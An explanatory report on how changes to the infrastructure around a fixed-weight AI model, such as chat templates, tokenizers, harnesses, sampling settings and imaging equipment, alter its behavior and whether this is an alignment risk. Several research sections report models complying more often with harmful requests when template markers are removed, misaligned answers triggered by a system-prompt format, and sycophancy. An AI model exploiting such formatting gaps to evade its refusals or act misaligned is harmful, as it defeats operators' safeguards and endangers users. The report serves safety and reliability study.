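# Infrastructure changes beneath an AI model as an unmonitored alignment risk

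## What lies between a model's weights and its behavior

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for computing with them. Training produces the weights, which normally don't change after release. To use them, other software has to turn a question or a scan into numbers, run the computation on a chip, and turn the result into a sentence, a command to another program or a mark on a radiologist's screen. The model's infrastructure is all of this machinery, from the keyboard or sensor to the effect in the world. People update and replace parts of it all the time, which can change the behavior users see even when the weights stay the same. Companies have documented incidents of this kind, including some in which answers merely got worse and others that involved harmful conduct or missing safeguards.

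Official definitions are vague about where an AI model ends and the surrounding system begins, which matters for deciding who is responsible for a failure. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In one case the paper discusses, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components of their system had elicited the material.

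A model's behavior can change even when its weights don't. The AI company Anthropic has become more cautious on this point. In April 2024, when some users complained that its Claude 3 model had got worse since launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same file and running the same software: "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." Simon Willison reposted the comment on his blog. Anthropic now guarantees fixed weights for each model ID in *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for developers, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights can change. It expects the resulting differences to be minor, but tells customers who notice odd behavior from a previously stable model that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

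### One request to an assistant

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how many vacation days they have left and whether it can book Friday off. Four parties may affect the answer: the developer that trained the model, the host that runs it on its computers, the operator that built the assistant, and the tool owner that maintains the program for booking leave. One company may fill all four roles, or the parties may have no contact with one another, which is common when the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

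The employee's text first reaches the harness, the software that builds the model's prompt, keeps the conversation history, runs tool calls and determines when to stop. The operator writes or buys the harness and can change it without telling the developer. Differences in the harness can make two products built on the same model feel completely different, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

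The harness puts a system prompt before the question, with standing instructions from the operator on matters such as tone and permitted subjects. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt in its own Claude apps, as it explains in *System prompts*. Those updates do not apply to customers who call the model directly through its programming interface (API), so app users and API customers get the same weights with different instructions. Anthropic also does not publish every version it uses. When an outside operator edits its own system prompt, the text passes through the host's servers, but nobody notifies the developer.

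Next the harness searches a retrieval index, a store of documents, and pastes relevant passages into the prompt. Here it would fetch the leave policy. *Compass* (2026) treats a configuration of this kind of pipeline as one complete set of values for its settings, such as how many documents to fetch and which model to use. The operator controls the settings but may not control the documents. Whoever in the personnel department rewrites the leave policy changes the assistant's answer, possibly without knowing that an assistant uses it, and the model's developer is even further removed from the change than the operator.

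A language model receives its input as one continuous sequence, so a chat template wraps each message in control markers to show where the operator's instructions stop and the user's words begin. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that formats can differ even between models that share the same base. IBM's *openai-harmony-0.0.8 metadata and description* reproduces OpenAI's warning that its open-weight gpt-oss models will not work correctly without their own format. The developer usually writes the template and ships it with the weights, but the host's software applies it. The party importing a model can also supply the template. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* asks customers to include the template file if they want Amazon's Bedrock service to use a custom one.

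The tokenizer then splits the formatted text into units and replaces each with a number. The developer supplies the tokenizer, but the host chooses the code that runs it, and mismatches between the two are hard to see. In *Tokenization Gotchas*, Hamel printed the numbers that two programs produced for the same opening of a prompt. One program encoded a square bracket as 518, and the other encoded the same bracket as 29961. Sebastian Raschka describes a related error in which the template and the tokenizer each add a marker for the start of the text. The prompt with the extra marker looks almost identical when converted back into words, but the model may behave differently. The developer learns of such errors only if someone traces and reports them.

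The weights are first used when the serving stack, meaning the routing, compilers, numerical code and chips that run the model, computes a score for every possible next token (the tokenizer's unit). The host owns this stack. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), OpenAI told customers that it might update the numerical configuration a few times a year and offered them a fingerprint, a code returned with each answer that would change when the configuration did. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks that fingerprint as deprecated, which usually means a feature will be removed.

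A sampler picks one token from the scores. Its main setting is the temperature, T, which divides each score z before the software turns scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the sampler picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Another setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens. At 0.1, the sampler keeps only the tokens that make up the top 10% of the probability. The host sets defaults, which the operator can often override. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, learned of wrong settings when users complained of strange benchmark scores. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of those complaints to misused sampling settings and adds that the company's later tests found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts.

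The host may also run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or answers for dangerous content and can block or log them. Engineers can retrain this classifier or switch it off without changing the main model.

To book Friday off, the model writes specially formatted text, which a parser has to recognize as a tool call before the harness can run it. Much can go wrong in this process, as an engineer found when running Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source serving program. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that, on a standard set of 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM.

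The engineer found three causes, all outside the weights. First, for security reasons, vLLM passed the chat template only the options that the template code declared. It silently dropped the option that adds the marker opening the model's turn, so the model continued the text instead of replying. Second, vLLM converted old messages with no content into a list, which the template printed into the prompt as code. Third, the parser accepted only one style of label for tool calls and discarded otherwise valid calls that used another style. Moonshot's service avoided this last problem by renaming old labels before the model received them, but that step was not included with the downloaded weights. After repairs to the template, about a thousand calls succeeded.

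The tool owner controls the last layer. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the owner writes each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and the model chooses among tools based on that text. The list of tools may change over time. Tool servers should notify applications that have subscribed to these changes, but the standard has no provision for notifying the model's developer.

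### One X-ray

Different parties control the steps that produce a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, before a model reads it. The detector turns the X-rays that pass through the breast into a grid of numbers. Its maker determines how it responds, and the hospital decides when to recalibrate or replace it. The maker's software then adjusts contrast and sharpness for human viewers. A software update that radiologists like may give the model quite different pixels for the same breast.

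Such changes are called acquisition shift, where the input data change because of the equipment or processing that records them. *RadEdit* (2023) lists the imaging protocol and the scanner's manufacturer, hardware and software among the causes. The effects include changes in resolution, contrast, the patient's position and markings on the image.

The image file has a header that records details such as the machine, the side and view of the breast, the pixel size, and whether high values mean bright or dark. Hospital equipment fills in most of these fields, and the hospital's routing software uses them to decide which images go to the model. A technician who renames a type of examination can therefore stop images from reaching the model without triggering an error message.

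Preprocessing code, often written by the model developer, shrinks the image to the model's input size and rescales its brightness. This is the only step before the weights that the developer is likely to control, but the code still depends on the header. If the header gives the wrong pixel size, the code will resize the image incorrectly.

The model then produces a score, and the system compares it with a decision threshold, the score above which it acts. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.30, the system would not flag a woman whose image scores 0.28, but it would flag her if a processing update raised the score for the same breast to 0.31. Across thousands of women, small shifts like this can change the recall rate, the share of women whom a screening program calls back for further tests. The hospital or the model's supplier can also change the recall rate by moving the threshold.

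The developer knows about changes to its own preprocessing, and to the threshold if it sets that too. It relies on the hospital to tell it about any others. The equipment maker may not know which AI products a hospital runs on its images, and the people who install a detector may not be the people who bought the model.

### What counts as an infrastructure change

This report covers only cases in which the weights stay fixed. It excludes new model versions, because their developers know that the weights have changed. It also excludes training pipeline faults that alter the weights, because a test of the model itself might find them.

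A change in the people a model serves is also different from a change in its infrastructure. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give a way to distinguish the two. Let Z be a patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and X the image. Population shift is a change in P(Z), the mix of anatomies among patients. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), the image that a given anatomy produces, and it corresponds to a change in infrastructure. For an assistant, a rush of tax questions in April would be a population shift, while a new chat template would be an infrastructure change.

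In practice, changes in scanners and changes in patients tend to occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on high-resolution MRI scans of mostly younger patients, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and patients of other ages. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports a similar real case. The models performed worse when moved between institutions, but the patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke, and those in a third dataset were older. The share of malignant cases also varied widely: 36 of 78 in Duke's test set, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in the third dataset. The drop therefore couldn't be attributed to the scanners alone. Terminology can also obscure the distinction, as when the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies both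 new scanners and new patient populations as "covariate shift".

### "Alignment" and "unmonitored"

Alignment has two senses that are easy to confuse. It can refer to how a model tends to act as a result of its training. Anthropic uses this sense when it describes training Claude Sonnet 5.5 so that its behavior fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Alignment can also refer to whether the whole system does what its operators and users intend.

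Infrastructure changes affect the two senses of alignment differently. If a safeguard classifier stops running, the model's dispositions stay the same, but the system gives answers that the operator meant to block. A mammogram model has no real dispositions, so only the system sense applies to it. A broken chat template is harder to classify, because the weights hold the same tendencies as before but the model is acting on a garbled version of the conversation. Someone who thinks alignment is only about dispositions will probably call most of these cases reliability faults, though that disagreement is partly about what "alignment" means.

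A change is unmonitored when nobody has set up a test or alarm that would reveal it, even if people know the change happened. A hospital knows when it has bought a new detector, but the change is unmonitored if nobody compares the model's scores before and after. One way to monitor a live system is to repeatedly send it a fixed set of inputs, called a probe set, and check whether the outputs have changed.

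Ordinary monitoring software mostly looks for outages and errors, so it misses silent failures, which change behavior without causing either. The dropped marker in vLLM was a silent failure. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a year of operation in which measuring each model's speed, throughput and error rate also failed to reveal system-level problems. The engineers responded by tracing response time through every component of the pipeline. This will find a slow component, but it would miss a fast one that returns the wrong documents.

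## Why unchanged weights can behave differently: the theory

A model can behave differently with the same weights because the weights define a function, and a function can give different results when its input changes. It is harder to work out how much the behavior can change, and whether test results from before an infrastructure change still apply after it.

Let x be a situation in the world, such as an employee with a question about vacation or a woman having a mammogram. Let E be everything that turns the situation into the model's input, M the model with its fixed weights, and D everything that turns the model's output into an effect. The deployed system is then:

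action = D(M(E(x)))

For the vacation assistant, E includes the harness, the retrieval index, the chat template and the tokenizer, while D includes the sampler, the parser and the booking tool. For the mammogram, E includes everything from the detector to the preprocessing code, and D is the decision threshold plus whatever the clinic does with a flagged image. Serving hardware is harder to classify because it carries out M itself. One can treat M as the exact function that the weights define and count the chips' rounding errors as part of D.

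A safety test runs the system on a set of situations and averages some loss, a score for how bad each action was. The result measures the combination (E, M, D) that the testers ran. If an engineer later replaces E with E′, users get D(M(E′(x))), which nobody has measured. The old result may still hold, but identical weights are not enough reason to think so. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, similarly divides an agent into a model, a harness and an environment, and concludes that "safety is a property of the model operating through a particular harness".

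Most published safety scores come from a bare model, which few people use. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds (another word for harnesses). Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled score by less than two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question among several model calls and merges the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points. The splitting step had dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the calls, so the model was answering a different kind of question.

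Even the direction of the effect depended on the model. On the same items from a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras also found that multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions give quite different safety scores, and attributes that gap to measurement. Some of the map-reduce effect may therefore be a change in what the test measures. Still, *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) also reports that some harnesses increased compliance with harmful requests, while others reduced it or left it about the same.

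### How far the behavior can move

There is a simple limit on the damage when only E changes. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Let P be the joint distribution of situations and model inputs before the change, and P′ the same distribution afterwards. Then:

|new expected loss − old expected loss| ≤ TV(P, P′)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under P and under P′. To see why the limit holds, let g(x, z) be the average loss when the situation is x and the model's input is z. Since M and D are fixed, g is the same before and after the infrastructure change. The change in expected loss is the sum of g(x, z) × [P′(x, z) − P(x, z)] over all pairs. The sum is largest when g is 1 wherever P′ exceeds P and 0 everywhere else, when it equals the total variation distance.

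If E is deterministic and the mix of situations stays the same, this distance is the share of situations whose model input changes. For example, if a new retrieval setting alters the prompt for 2% of requests, a system with an average loss of 0.05 will have an average loss of at most 0.07 after the change.

The joint distribution of inputs and correct answers matters because a comparison of inputs alone can miss a fault. If a routing fault swaps patients' mammograms, the model receives exactly the same collection of images as before, but the results go to the wrong women. An older bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates, has a separate term for this kind of change. It limits the new loss by the old loss, the distance between the two input distributions, and the difference between the rules that link inputs to correct answers. According to *A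 survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), this was the first result to relate a model's performance in two different domains.

The bound is useless for a new tokenizer. It comes from domain adaptation theory, which assumes that the set of possible inputs stays the same and only their probabilities change, as *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) explains. A new tokenizer changes what the numbers stand for. Even if the old and new number sequences were combined into one large set, almost no request would produce the same sequence as before, so the distance would be at or near 1. The bound would then allow the loss to change by up to 1, which was already obvious. The mismatched square bracket that Hamel found has the same effect if it opens every prompt, because the bound depends only on whether the inputs differ, not on whether the difference matters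 to the model.

The bound also assumes that D stays fixed. When someone switches off a safeguard classifier that checks answers, the model's inputs do not change, but more dangerous answers get through. The same reasoning can be applied to the joint distribution of situations and final actions. The resulting bound covers changes to D, and for changes to E it is never looser than the original. However, someone has to run the changed system to find the distance, so this bound cannot replace a test.

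Even a small bound may provide little reassurance if rare errors are catastrophic. Suppose one request in a million led to a catastrophe before a change, and the distance is 0.001. The bound allows up to 1,001 catastrophes per million requests afterwards. A spot check could easily miss the problem. If the change affects one request in a thousand, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no affected requests. The risk is greater with agents because each action shapes the next input. If a change has at most a 1% chance of altering each step, it can alter up to about 40% of 50-step tasks.

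### A threshold that no longer fits

A change can also do a lot of harm without making the model any worse at its main job. Consider a hypothetical breast-screening model. Its scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 0 for healthy women, a mean of 2.5 for women with cancer, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The clinic recalls anyone who scores above 1.25, and 1% of the women have cancer. Then an equipment upgrade adds 0.75 to every score. The table also includes an upgrade that subtracts 0.75.

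| | Before | Scores up by 0.75 | Scores down by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers flagged) | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not flagged) | 89% | 69% | 98% |
| Recall rate | 11% | 32% | 3% |
| Healthy women recalled, per 10,000 screened | 1,046 | 3,055 | 225 |
| Cancers missed, per 10,000 screened | 11 | 2 | 31 |

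The area under the ROC curve is a standard measure of a diagnostic model. *CheXstray* (2022), which describes a monitoring system for chest X-ray models, explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order, so the area stays at 0.96. Sensitivity and specificity do change, because they depend on where the scores fall relative to the threshold. After the upward shift, the threshold is only half a standard deviation above the healthy average, and 31% of healthy women score above it. Tracking the area over time, which *CheXstray* calls "clear-cut evidence" of drift, would not detect this shift.

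A clinic would probably notice if its recall rate nearly tripled. The downward shift is more dangerous because fewer recalls might look like an improvement while the number of missed cancers also nearly triples. Once someone understands the problem, either shift is easy to correct by moving the threshold by the same 0.75.

In this example, the bound also depends heavily on where we measure the distance. The upgrade probably alters every image, so the distance between the old and new inputs is 1. If we instead measure the scores together with whether each woman has cancer, the distance is 0.29. The overall error rate actually rises by 0.20, from 11% to 31%.

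Real upgrades are less uniform than a constant shift, but *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in mammograms from unfamiliar scanners. Thresholds on measurements have the same weakness. According to *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026), a change in how CT software reconstructs images can alter the measured size of a lung nodule enough to change the follow-up recommendation, and the image header does not show which reconstruction the scanner used.

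### Entangled systems

Engineers at Google described this kind of problem years before language models became common. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued that machine learning systems build up hard-to-see technical debt, a software term for the future maintenance work that shortcuts create. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out.

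The best-known principle in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so a change in one may affect how the model uses the others. The principle partly concerns retrained models, whose weights adjust to the change. It is narrower when the weights are fixed, but it still applies. For example, if a model's score is the product of two inputs, doubling one doubles the effect of the other, though a model that only adds its inputs has no such interaction. Taken literally, the principle is an exaggeration, since plenty of changes do nothing noticeable. It is better as a warning that engineers can rarely tell in advance which changes are safe.

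Sculley and colleagues also point out that improving one component can make the whole system worse if its remaining errors overlap more with those of other components. Suppose a model wrongly answers 10% of dangerous requests and a safeguard classifier independently misses 10%. Harmful answers then get through on 1% of these requests. If a new classifier misses only 5%, but the model wrongly answers all of those, harmful answers get through on 5%, five times as many as before.

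Unstable data dependencies are inputs that another team or system can change at any time. In the paper's example, a signal has been badly calibrated for a long time and the model has adapted to the error. When the signal's owner corrects it without notice, the model suddenly performs worse. A hospital could cause the same problem by repairing a detector that had always read slightly low. The paper suggests keeping a frozen copy of the signal until someone has checked the new version, though the copy may go out of date. An operator can do this with a retrieval index, but a hospital can hardly do it with a detector it has already removed.

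Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the owner's knowledge. A clinic might feed a model's cancer scores into a program that schedules appointments. The model then has more than one D, and its owner can test only the ones they know about. Ordinary software has tools that trace which code depends on which, but Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were far less common. Their paper draws on experience at Google and includes no experiments, so it explains well how such failures arise but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

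### Is this an alignment risk?

Everything described so far could be treated as a matter of software quality rather than alignment. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), an influential essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives one reason to do so. It defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has made a mistake but is still aligned, and the same seems true of a model that does its best with a garbled prompt. Christiano grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but prefers the narrow one because he thinks the extra problems are less urgent and probably need very different techniques.

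The strongest part of the case for calling these faults reliability bugs is that they need different techniques from misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks by the remedies they need. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause, and standard safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, can greatly reduce it. Misalignment requires better training and defenses against the model itself. The screening clinic needs a new threshold, and research into the goals of AI systems would not help it find one. If "alignment" covers every parser bug, the word no longer identifies the problems that need special methods.

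One reply is that standard engineering works only if somebody knows there is something to test, and the parties behind the vacation assistant don't have to tell each other about changes. That is a weakness, but the obvious remedy is better engineering and notification, which people on the reliability side would welcome.

A better argument for using "alignment" more broadly starts with the people who rely on safety claims. A company that buys an assistant wants to know whether it will leak personnel files, and an assurance about the weights alone does not settle that. Regulators and the public are in a similar position. If developers present test results as evidence that a product is safe, anything that can invalidate those results is a safety matter. But a safety matter is not necessarily an alignment matter. A claim about a car's safety has to cover its brakes, for example, but worn brake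 pads are not a problem of wrong goals. This objection is weaker against those who use "alignment" in the system sense.

The remaining argument is that the fault lies in the weights. If a model behaves well only when its prompt has a certain format, then training taught it good conduct too narrowly, and an infrastructure change merely exposes this. There is some evidence that models learn this way. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the later stages of training, in which developers combine many separate datasets to turn a raw model into an assistant. They found that models pick up accidental patterns, such as a link between a style of question and a type of answer. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. If refusals of dangerous requests depend on similar cues, a new template could remove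 those cues.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) demonstrated something close to this with misaligned conduct in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with examples of insecure computer code, then asked eight unrelated open-ended questions. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. When a system prompt told them to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% for models trained on a mix with 20% insecure code. A harness update that added this instruction would be routine, and a standard test of these models would not have predicted its effect.

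The experiment shows that such a fault can exist, but not that deployed models have it, so someone on the reliability side can fairly object that the researchers planted the bad data themselves and chose a format that matched it. They can also object that many of the failures in one open model look like ordinary data bugs, since Murray and colleagues traced them to identifiable patterns in its training data. This objection is weaker because Shah and colleagues define misaligned behavior as harm that happens for "intrinsic" reasons, ones present in the model or its training, and they explicitly include faulty training data. They contrast this with a model that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Their framework is the one that best supports the reliability side, yet under it the shifted screening scores are mistakes and the Python case is misalignment.

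### Cases that would separate the two

After an infrastructure change, it is useful to check whether the model is still competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes an agent that can no longer act effectively from one that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with one that took the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and kept losing points, even though it could see the losses. A model that rambles because of a bad chat template is much like the agent with the flipped view, while a model that gives fluent, capable help with a poisoning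 would be closer to the agent following the wrong expert.

It also matters whether the model still received the information it needed. If a harness drops the operator's rule against discussing salaries, a model that discusses them never received the rule. The failure is much less excusable if the rule is still in the prompt and only the punctuation around it has changed. The posts that xAI's chatbot Grok made in July 2025, after a change to its instructions, are harder to classify because the model was arguably following its prompt.

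Another test is to make the same change around different weights. Dubiński and colleagues did this with system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt produced misaligned answers in versions of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on insecure code with an instruction to be evil, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. So the prompt alone could not explain the behavior.

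Repeated sampling might also help. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) runs a fixed model many times on the same task and splits its error into bias (consistent errors) and variance (inconsistent ones). It associates bias with systematic misalignment and variance with industrial accidents. These associations can mislead when the fault is in the infrastructure. The screening upgrade pushes every score in the same direction, so its effect is pure bias, even though the model has no goals that could be misaligned. Bias is also hard to define for open-ended safety questions, where the paper measures only variance.

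None of these tests will settle every case. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that in practice a wrong goal often damages a system's abilities too, which makes the two kinds of failure hard to tell apart. The clearest evidence of an alignment failure would be a released model that refuses a dangerous request in one template and reliably gives competent help in another, while comparable models refuse in both. The request and the operator's rules would have to be intact in both templates. If all the models broke down in the new template, or if restoring a missing instruction fixed the problem, it would be more accurate to call the failure a reliability bug.

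## Experiments on tokenizers, prompt formats and serving hardware

Researchers have tested how much a language model's behavior changes when they keep its weights fixed and vary the encoding of the text, the format of the prompt or the arithmetic used to run it. Most of these experiments use open-weight models small enough to run on one chip. The wording of answers changes very often. Large changes in accuracy or refusals are less common and depend heavily on the model.

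### One text, several token sequences

A tokenizer's vocabulary contains whole words, word fragments and single letters, so the same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways. For example, "cat" with a space in front may be a single token, but it could also be built from [space] and [cat], or from [space], [c] and [at]. Each version decodes to exactly the same characters. Tokenizers follow fixed rules and always choose the same version, so a model learns only from that one.

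In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 standard benchmarks to three instruction-tuned models, which are trained to answer requests rather than merely continue a text, and split the text at random into smaller tokens than usual. On average, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal score, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When every character became its own token, these figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Losses were severe on some benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, random splits cut OLMo's accuracy from 77% to about 40%, while Qwen lost less than two percentage points.

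A model's usual way of encoding text isn't always the best one. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Raw models, which have had no instruction tuning, coped far worse than instruction-tuned ones. Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds treat the unusual splits as misspellings. A raw model carries on in the same style and soon produces nonsense, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned that its reply is a separate turn and need not imitate the prompt. None of the 20 benchmarks measures refusals, so we can't assume that safety training is equally robust.

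A mismatched vocabulary is a much worse fault. In the experiment above, every token number kept the meaning the model had learned. But if a host loads the wrong tokenizer, its number for "cat" may be the one the model learned for "treaty", and the whole prompt becomes a string of unrelated fragments. An engineer can check for this by converting the numbers back into text with the model's own tokenizer, which recovers the original text from a variant encoding but not from a mismatched one.

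Variant encodings also arise by accident in agents. The model produces tokens, the server converts them to text, and the harness searches that text for tool calls and adds it to the history. At the next step, the tokenizer encodes the whole history again. If the model wrote [c][at], the new prompt may contain [cat] instead. Developers call this retokenization drift. *Polar* (2026), which describes a training system for agents, credits vLLM and the Agent Lightning project with drawing attention to it in 2025.

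The drift is mainly a problem in training, where the software has to reward or penalize the exact tokens that the model chose. *AT²PO* (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen3 4B to use a search tool and attributed the instability of one mostly to re-encoding. In a deployed agent the weights no longer change, but the model still receives a slightly different prompt at each step. According to *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), harnesses sometimes also change the text itself by altering spaces or the structure of tool calls. A few re-split tokens would probably do little harm to a strong model, judging by the results in *Broken Tokens?*, but altered tool calls are more worrying.

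### Missing, extra and wrong markers

One superfluous marker in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy by several points. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five serving programs with the same weights, prompts and type of chip. One program, Ollama, added a marker for the start of the text even though the researchers had already formatted the prompt and configured Ollama not to change it. Removing that marker raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 8.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 7.4 points for a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. It made no difference to Qwen3 4B, whose template doesn't use such a marker.

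Missing markers clearly affect refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies further training, but it also tests three unmodified models for comparison. Each model received 1,600 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with different parts of the template removed. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with, according to an automatic judge.

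| Prompt format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| Without start and end markers | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| Without role tags | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Plain "Instruction" and "Response" labels | 35.4% | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| Request alone | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Every model complied more often in every altered format. Qwen complied most often when its template lacked only the role tags, which suggests that an incomplete template can be worse than none. Because the 1,600 requests are five versions each of 320 harmful behaviors, the smallest differences, such as Gemma's rise from 11.6% to 14.5%, may be noise, though the larger ones are not.

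Incoherent output probably doesn't explain the results, since it would more likely have lowered the numbers. In another experiment in the same paper, a different automatic judge counted repetitive and off-topic text as non-compliance, which made a rambling model look safer than it was. Because the requests were also intact, the results come close to the alignment failure described earlier. They are an imperfect example because the models still refused most of the requests and all three shifted in the same direction.

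Refusals depend on formatting, plausibly because the template sits just before the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) presented evidence that safety training mostly affects a reply's first few tokens. A model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest follows from that opening. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, proposed that models rely too much on information gathered in the template when they decide whether a request is safe. Earlier, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reported that when developers train a model further, the templates used during that training and afterwards play a crucial role in whether Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo stay aligned.

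*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changed only the tag that marked who had written a message and kept the text identical down to the byte. The tag affected whether models pointed out an error in the message. An agent harness that wrongly labels a tool's output as the model's own words could therefore change how carefully the model checks that output.

A model's official chat template does not always produce the most accurate answers. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, 1,000 times in each of three formats. The model was wrong 95% of the time in its chat template, 100% in a question-and-answer format and 0% in a simpler format. That result covers only one question, but *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) also found that the native template lowered accuracy for all six models it tested on a sample of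 200 questions. That study allowed only about 50 tokens per answer, which may have penalized the longer replies that a chat template encourages. Still, an operator who chooses a format by accuracy alone could easily remove the markers that a model's refusals depend on.

Template mistakes also occur outside experiments. *Ekka* (2026) sorted 70 reported silent errors in serving software by cause. About a quarter belonged to a group that includes misconfigured chat templates.

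### Why the order of addition changes the result

Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can affect the total. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only eight binary digits of precision. Between 256 and 512, it can store even whole numbers but not odd ones. If a chip adds 256, 1 and 1 from left to right, it rounds the first sum, 257, down to 256, and adding the last 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

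A 32-bit format gets this sum right in either order because it keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change the less significant digits of a result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

A model computes a huge number of such sums to score each token. The chip splits each sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the partial totals. A low-level program called a kernel does this, and how it divides the work depends on the size of the job and the design of the chip. A different chip may therefore add the same numbers in a different order.

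The size of the job depends partly on other users, since hosts save money by processing several requests together in a batch. The number of requests in the batch may change how the kernel divides the sums for the employee's vacation question, even though other people's requests never enter those sums. The same question can then get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times of day.

This helps explain why hosted models give varying answers even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, names changes in server load, and therefore in batch size, as the main cause, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. The post challenges that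 explanation because a typical run of a model usually contains no addition whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

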